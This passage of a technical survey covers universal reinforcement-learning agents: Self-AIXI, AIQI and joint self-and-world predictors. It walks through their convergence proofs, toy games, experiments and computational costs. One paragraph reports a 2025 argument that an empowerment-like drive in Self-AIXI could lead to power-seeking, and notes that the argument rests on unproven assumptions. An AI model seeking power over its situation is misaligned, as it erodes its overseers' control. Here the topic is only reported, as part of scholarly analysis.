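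Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper also characterizes the predictable sources without unproven assumptions. The characterization divides a sequence of $N$ bits into blocks of constant length and describes each block by a fast program that may read the earlier blocks. For every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, an efficient program can predict the next bit to within $\varepsilon$ at nearly all positions if and only if, for some block length, the expected total description is at most $\varepsilon N$ bits longer than the entropy of the source. In the hidden-seed environment, each 20-bit block takes about 20 bits to describe, so a million percepts take about a million bits, although the entropy is at most 128 bits. The description of each longer block could include the seed, but if the seeds keep growing, they eventually exceed any constant block length.

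One explicit family of algorithms predicts every source that meets this condition. Each algorithm runs random programs on the earlier blocks until one prints the bits of the current block seen so far, then uses that program's next output bit as its prediction. Matching 20 bits takes about a million attempts, multiplied by a constant that depends on the universal computer. Hirahara and Nanashima say this constant may make the method too slow for practical use.

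Some evidence suggests that much natural data is predictable. In 2018, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier found that deep learning models compress their training data very well when they encode each part using what they have learned from the earlier parts. The data therefore contain patterns that a fast program can find, but the unexplained remainder may not be random. It could be generated from a hidden seed, and no efficient test could distinguish it from random data. An efficient agent can treat the remainder as coin tosses in either case. Unless the agent later learns the seed, it gives up only rewards that no other efficient agent could reliably collect from the same percepts.

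## 2023 to 2026: agents that replace planning by prediction

An agent that follows AIXI's design has to search the tree of possible futures for good actions, even if it predicts its percepts quickly. Two recent agents avoid this search. Self-AIXI (2023) predicts its own later actions, and AIQI (2026) predicts how much reward it will collect, so each only has to compare the actions available now. Both approach optimal behavior under certain conditions, but meeting those conditions requires much of the same work as planning.

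### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans from scratch after every percept. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero reuse the results of earlier searches by training a neural network to predict the moves their search selects and using it to guide later searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, extends this idea to an agent that learns to predict its own actions and does no search.

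Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which serves as its model of itself. A policy gains weight in $\zeta$ whenever it gave a high probability to the action that the agent then took. For an agent that does not discount, the value of continuing as the self-model predicts is

$$V^{\zeta}(h) = \sum_{a}\zeta(a \mid h)\sum_{e}\xi(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[r + V^{\zeta}(hae)\bigr].$$

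This is the expectimax recursion with an average over predicted actions in place of the maximum. Self-AIXI computes the expected reward of each action it could take now, assuming it will then behave as $\zeta$ predicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a two-move game. A safe first move earns a reward of 0.6 whatever the second move is. After a risky first move, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. AIXI makes the risky move because it plans to go left next. Self-AIXI makes the risky move only if it assigns a probability above 0.6 to going left next.

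Choosing the best current action and following the predicted behavior afterward is never worse than following the predicted behavior throughout. Each choice therefore tends to be slightly better than what the self-model predicted, and the self-model then learns from it. After a risky move, for example, Self-AIXI always goes left because it has no later moves to predict. Once the self-model has learned this, the agent values the risky move correctly.

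### What the convergence proof needs

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI under the mixture $\xi$ goes to zero. With a further condition on how well $\xi$ predicts the results of AIXI's actions, the difference in the true environment also goes to zero. The proof relies on two assumptions about the agent itself.

One condition is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues do not construct a class that satisfies this grain-of-truth condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later did so with reflective oracles. If the policies and environments share an oracle, a program with access to that oracle can run Self-AIXI, so the class contains its policy.

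The other assumption concerns actions that the agent rarely takes. The proof first shows that the agent's one-step gap goes to zero. This gap is the amount it could gain by choosing the best action now and then returning to its predicted behavior. If the gap is below $\beta$, the total loss is below

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much further from optimal the predicted behavior is after neglected actions than after the usual ones. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.001, the loss is below 0.025. But for this discount the bound fails altogether once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.053. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes of environments, while Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of classes.

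Self-AIXI can fail in the two-move game. Suppose its self-model contains only two policies: a careful one that always plays safe but would go left after a risky move, and one that picks every move at random. Only the random policy ever makes a risky move, so the self-model predicts that a random move will follow it. Self-AIXI therefore values the risky move at 0.5 and always plays safe, as the careful policy does, earning 0.6 per game forever instead of 1. This happens even though the self-model contains the agent's own policy and predicts its actual moves more and more accurately.

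In this example, the agent treats its next action as evidence about which policy it follows. One formula in the 2023 paper leaves out this update. If the careful policy has a weight of 0.99, that formula gives the risky move a value of $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$ instead of 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues consider the formula a mistake, inconsistent with the rest of the paper. They point out that it would make Self-AIXI use a kind of causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, whereas the update makes it use evidential decision theory, which also considers what the action reveals.

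### Self-prediction inside a tree search

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in a version of MC-AIXI. Their agent still searches a tree with 500 simulations per action, but when a simulation leaves the known part of the tree, context tree weighting predicts the agent's moves instead of choosing them at random. They ran each agent once on five of the 2011 problems, for 10,000 steps. The average rewards over the last 2,000 steps were:

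| Problem | Random moves in simulations | Self-predicted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction clearly helped in the last three problems, and Catt and colleagues consider the differences in the other two insignificant. The experiment had only one run per problem, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Both agents plan, so the experiment tests self-prediction as an aid to planning.

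Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, add to Self-AIXI's choice rule a penalty for differences between the self-model and the optimal policy. They interpret the penalty as a drive toward states in which the agent has more control over its future, and argue that this drive could lead to power-seeking. Their argument relies on the 2023 convergence result, so it depends on the same unresolved conditions. The penalty also includes the optimal policy, which an agent that does not plan cannot compute directly.

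### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment. In February 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee introduced AIQI, an agent that does not need one, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns the values of actions or a policy directly from experience. But no one had proved that such an agent could be optimal in environments as general as AIXI's. AIQI stands for Universal AI with Q-Induction, where a Q-value is the expected return after a given history and action.

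The return at step $t$ is the discounted reward from that step on. AIQI cuts it off after $H$ steps,

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

and rounds it down to a multiple of $1/M$, so that only $M$ values are possible. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $H = 3$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is $0.5 \times (1 + 0.25) = 0.625$. With $M = 4$, it becomes 0.5.

AIQI learns from past returns, but it can't compute a return until it has received all the rewards that the return depends on. With $H = 3$, the return at step 20 depends on the rewards at steps 20, 21 and 22, so it isn't available when the agent chooses its action at step 21. AIQI therefore inserts a past return into the history only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N = 5$, the predictor for step 21 takes as input the complete history of actions and percepts, with the returns for steps 1, 6, 11 and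 16 each inserted between that step's action and percept. All four returns are available by then, since the return for step 16 depends on rewards only up to step 18. For step 22, a different predictor uses the returns for steps 2, 7, 12 and 17. AIQI needs $N$ predictors in total.

Each predictor is a mixture $\psi_n$ of return-predictors, each of which assigns a probability to every possible return, given the history and the action. The agent updates the mixture's weights by Bayes' rule whenever it learns a return. The mixtures take percepts as input but need not predict them, so AIQI does not have to model percepts that have no effect on its rewards, such as encrypted traffic.

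To choose an action after the history $h$, AIQI computes the average predicted return for each action,

$$\hat Q(h,a) = \sum_{z} z\;\psi(z \mid ha),$$

where $\psi$ is the mixture responsible for the current step. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it picks one of all the actions at random.

The returns come from AIQI's own behavior, so it learns the value of taking an action and then acting as it normally does. As with Self-AIXI, choosing the best current action improves that behavior, and later returns reflect the improvement.

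### What AIQI guarantees

AIQI also requires a grain of truth. For each of the $N$ mixtures, the class of return-predictors must contain the true distribution of returns when AIQI acts in the environment. This distribution depends on AIQI's choices, which depend on the mixtures. Kim and Lee point out that reflective oracles again provide a suitable class, as long as the environment can run with the same oracle and AIQI can break ties at random.

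Under this condition, they prove that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI with suitable settings is eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in its environment, with probability 1. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, achieves this for tolerances below 1/4 in a sufficiently general class of environments. AIQI is also eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the best value according to a Bayesian mixture of the environments, which is the standard that defines AIXI. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the environment that the others create for it, they converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. None of these results protects the agent from traps, and AIQI may enter one because it never stops exploring.

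The theorem asks for very fine settings. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 0.1, they are:

| Setting | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most 0.0005, or one step in 2,000 |
| Possible returns $M$ | at least 2,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | 149 steps |
| Insertion period $N$ | at least 226 steps |

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian mixture with a grain of truth eventually predicts returns accurately. AIQI's one-step gap therefore becomes small. Let $\delta(h)$ be this gap, and let $\Delta(h)$ be the total loss compared with an optimal policy. Kim and Lee show that

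$$\Delta(h) \le \delta(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h')\bigr],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, after the action for which AIQI's later behavior loses the most. Applying the inequality $L$ times leaves a sum of one-step gaps and a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$. In the example, 78 steps are enough to make the remainder smaller than 0.02.

These gaps lie along hypothetical futures that the agent may almost never visit. The proof for Self-AIXI needed its extra assumption to handle these futures, but AIQI does not need it because it explores. With two actions, AIQI takes each one with probability at least $\tau/2$, so it gives every sequence of $L$ actions a probability of at least $(\tau/2)^L$. A large prediction error along any such sequence would therefore raise the overall error, which goes to zero.

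This argument also relies on the gap between $N$ and $H$. With $H = 3$ and $N = 5$, the predictors for steps 21, 22 and 23 all have the returns they need at step 21, so the proof can cover hypothetical futures up to step 23. With $N = H$, it could cover only the current step.

The same argument works for Self-AIXI if it explores. Kim and Lee prove that this version comes within a tolerance that depends on its exploration rate, without the earlier assumption about rarely taken actions. The class of policies must still contain the agent's own, but here too a reflective oracle can provide such a class. In the two-move game with an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent makes a risky first move at least 5% of the time and then goes left 95% of the time. Given such a class, the self-model learns this, and the risky move's estimated value rises to 0.95.

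The results for AIQI extend to other discount weights that shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence. They do not cover the weights $1/k^2$, for which the effective horizon grows with the agent's age.

### Learning from another agent's actions

AIQI can fail if it learns from a history that another policy produced. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is self-optimizing, which means that if any policy can learn to act optimally from such a history in every environment of a class, so can AIXI. Kim and Lee show that AIQI lacks this property.

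Their proof uses a game much like the one above. In a two-move version, a safe first move earns a reward of 0.2, and a risky one earns 1 if the right second move follows and 0 otherwise. AIQI learns from the games of a player who picks the first move at random and, after a risky one, makes the right second move only 10% of the time. In these games, a risky start earns 0.1 on average and a safe start earns 0.2. AIQI therefore learns to prefer the safe start, although an agent that always takes the risk and follows up correctly earns 1 per game. An agent with a model of the game can work this out without having seen good play.

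If AIQI played the game itself, it would eventually explore the risky start, follow it with the right move and learn from the result. Its reliance on its own exploration makes it poorly suited to learning from recordings of other agents. Self-AIXI has a model of its environment, and Catt and colleagues prove that it is self-optimizing under an additional assumption about its self-model. They have not found an interesting pair of classes that meets all the assumptions.

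### The experiments with AIQI

Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI on three of the 2011 problems, with eight random seeds for each.

| | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of both agents | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Depth of the context trees | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Possible returns in AIQI-CTW | 9 | 9 | 13 |
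| Simulations per action in MC-AIXI | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Total steps, AIQI-CTW | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total steps, MC-AIXI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Kim and Lee report the rewards only as curves. Given the same computing time, AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI on all three problems. It decides much faster, so it can gain far more experience in that time. They add that MC-AIXI can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

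The comparison favors agents that decide quickly, because steps in these small simulated games take almost no time. Fast decisions would help less with a robot that needs a minute for each step. Kim and Lee also gave MC-AIXI fewer simulations than the 5,000, 250 and 500 that Veness and colleagues had reported for the same problems. They ran AIQI-CTW with $N = H$ and a minimum exploration rate of 0.01. The optimality theorem doesn't cover $N = H$, so it doesn't guarantee the good results.

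### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025). Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, which include the agent, its environment and any other agents. A single predictor covers both the agent's actions and its percepts, much as a language model can predict both sides of a conversation.

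With a joint predictor, an agent's own action can be evidence about what others will do. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player's choice is independent of the agent's, the agent always gets more by defecting. But if the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p)$, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself can set $p$ to 1 and cooperate.

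Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs follow from a preference for simple explanations. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two copies of it takes roughly 1,000 fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated agents of that size. A universal mixture therefore starts with much more weight on the universe with copies. They build such a mixture with reflective oracles, so that it contains the universe that the agents are in.

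If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. This can differ from a Nash equilibrium, which AIQI agents approach. Whether cooperating with a copy is rational depends on a dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, so the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does, by 2 points if the copy cooperates and by 1 point if it defects.

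Joint prediction alone does not remove planning. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues still choose their actions either by planning with the joint predictor or by learning a policy from it, as Self-AIXI does. Meulemans and colleagues criticize standard model-free learning for assuming that the future will resemble the past, an assumption that fails when other agents are learning too. AIQI does not assume this, because its predictors can use the whole history and represent returns that change over time.

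### The cost of one decision

AIQI needs one distribution of returns per action. On the 4 × 4 grid, which has four actions, it needs four distributions over 13 values, while MC-AIXI runs 40 simulations of up to 12 steps and so predicts up to 480 percepts. With two actions and the settings that the theorem requires for $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 0.1, AIQI computes 4,000 probabilities per decision. Expectimax with the same tolerance has to look 45 steps ahead, which with two percepts means considering about $10^{27}$ futures.

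Learning adds little to this, because each step makes only one more past return available, and that return updates only one of the $N$ mixtures. If the mixtures run in polynomial time, polynomial memory or exponential time, so does AIQI.

Self-AIXI needs more computation. An exact average over all futures has as many terms as expectimax, but Self-AIXI only has to evaluate predicted behavior, so it can estimate the average by sampling. About 18,000 simulated runs per action estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With a horizon of 90 steps, that means predicting about 1.6 million percepts and as many actions. The number of runs does not grow with the horizon, because each run follows one predicted course of action and doesn't search for the best one. Sampling works only if the agent can quickly draw percepts and actions from its two mixtures, starting from the current history. Catt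 and colleagues note that a naive implementation would evaluate every policy in the mixture separately, and suggest looking for shortcuts like those of context tree weighting.

### Where the planning went

Catt and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as moving computation from planning to prediction, but neither they nor Kim and Lee analyze how much computation prediction takes. The rest of this account is therefore inference from their theorems and earlier results on planning.

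Some of the effort goes into learning, because AIQI has to try actions in the world, whereas a planner with a model can simulate them. Suppose each game shows the agent a new formula with 40 variables and only one satisfying assignment. A planner that knows the rules can search through the $2^{40}$ assignments before it acts. AIQI receives a reward only if it plays the right assignment, which takes about a trillion games if it guesses at random. Until then, all its returns are zero, so it can't learn from them which actions are better. It can do well sooner only if some of its return-predictors can solve formulas, in which case those predictors do the search.

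The proof of AIQI's optimality relies on a similar kind of luck. In the example with 78 steps and two actions, exploration guarantees a given sequence of actions a probability of only about $10^{-281}$. The proof therefore uses a time after which the distance between the predicted and true probabilities is below about $3 \times 10^{-282}$, so that the errors along all such sequences are small enough. AIQI may become near-optimal much earlier, because it can improve its last moves first and then the moves that lead up to them. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so an agent that performs badly for the first $10^{100}$ steps can still satisfy it.

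The theorem does not conflict with the PSPACE-hardness of planning, partly because the hardness result requires a horizon that grows with the problem, while AIQI's guarantee covers only discounts with a bounded effective horizon.

A fast version of the guarantee for growing horizons, however, would make every problem in PSPACE solvable in randomized polynomial time. Suppose AIQI had a polynomial-time predictor and, after polynomially many training steps, came within 0.4 of the best value in every game of a given length against the verifier of an interactive proof. By the earlier reduction, a computer could then solve any PSPACE problem in that time by simulating the training.

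In these games, the percepts are only the verifier's coin tosses, which are trivial to predict. A near-optimal prover, however, almost always wins if the answer to the problem is yes and almost never wins if it is no, so predicting its return before the first move solves the problem. A predictor of returns can therefore be much harder to compute than a predictor of percepts for the same environment. AIQI needs about as much computation as its predictor, but that predictor has to account for the consequences of good play.

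By another diagonal argument, no polynomial-time version of AIQI can have a grain of truth in every polynomial-time environment. If AIQI has two actions and a polynomial-time predictor, a polynomial-time environment can run that predictor and give a reward of 1 for whichever action AIQI is less likely to take. AIQI then receives at most 1/2 per step on average, while another policy could receive 1 at every step. By Kim and Lee's theorem, AIQI would come closer to the optimum if it had a grain of truth, so it has none here.

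Adding slower return-predictors to the class does not solve this, because it also slows the mixture, so the class must then cover the behavior of an even slower agent. A reflective oracle ends the regress by randomizing, but no efficient program can replace it in general. The argument does not rule out a grain of truth in many ordinary environments, where nothing depends on the agent's exact computations.

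Replacing planning by prediction saves the most computation when similar situations recur, because the agent can reuse what it learned from earlier choices. It also requires that a fast predictor can represent the patterns in good play. Liberatore's result on the size of optimal policies implies that this is sometimes impossible. A compact and fast predictor of the returns of optimal play would give a compact optimal policy, because the agent could simply pick the action with the highest predicted return. Under the same assumption about complexity classes, some compactly described environments have no such policy, so training could not produce such a predictor for them.
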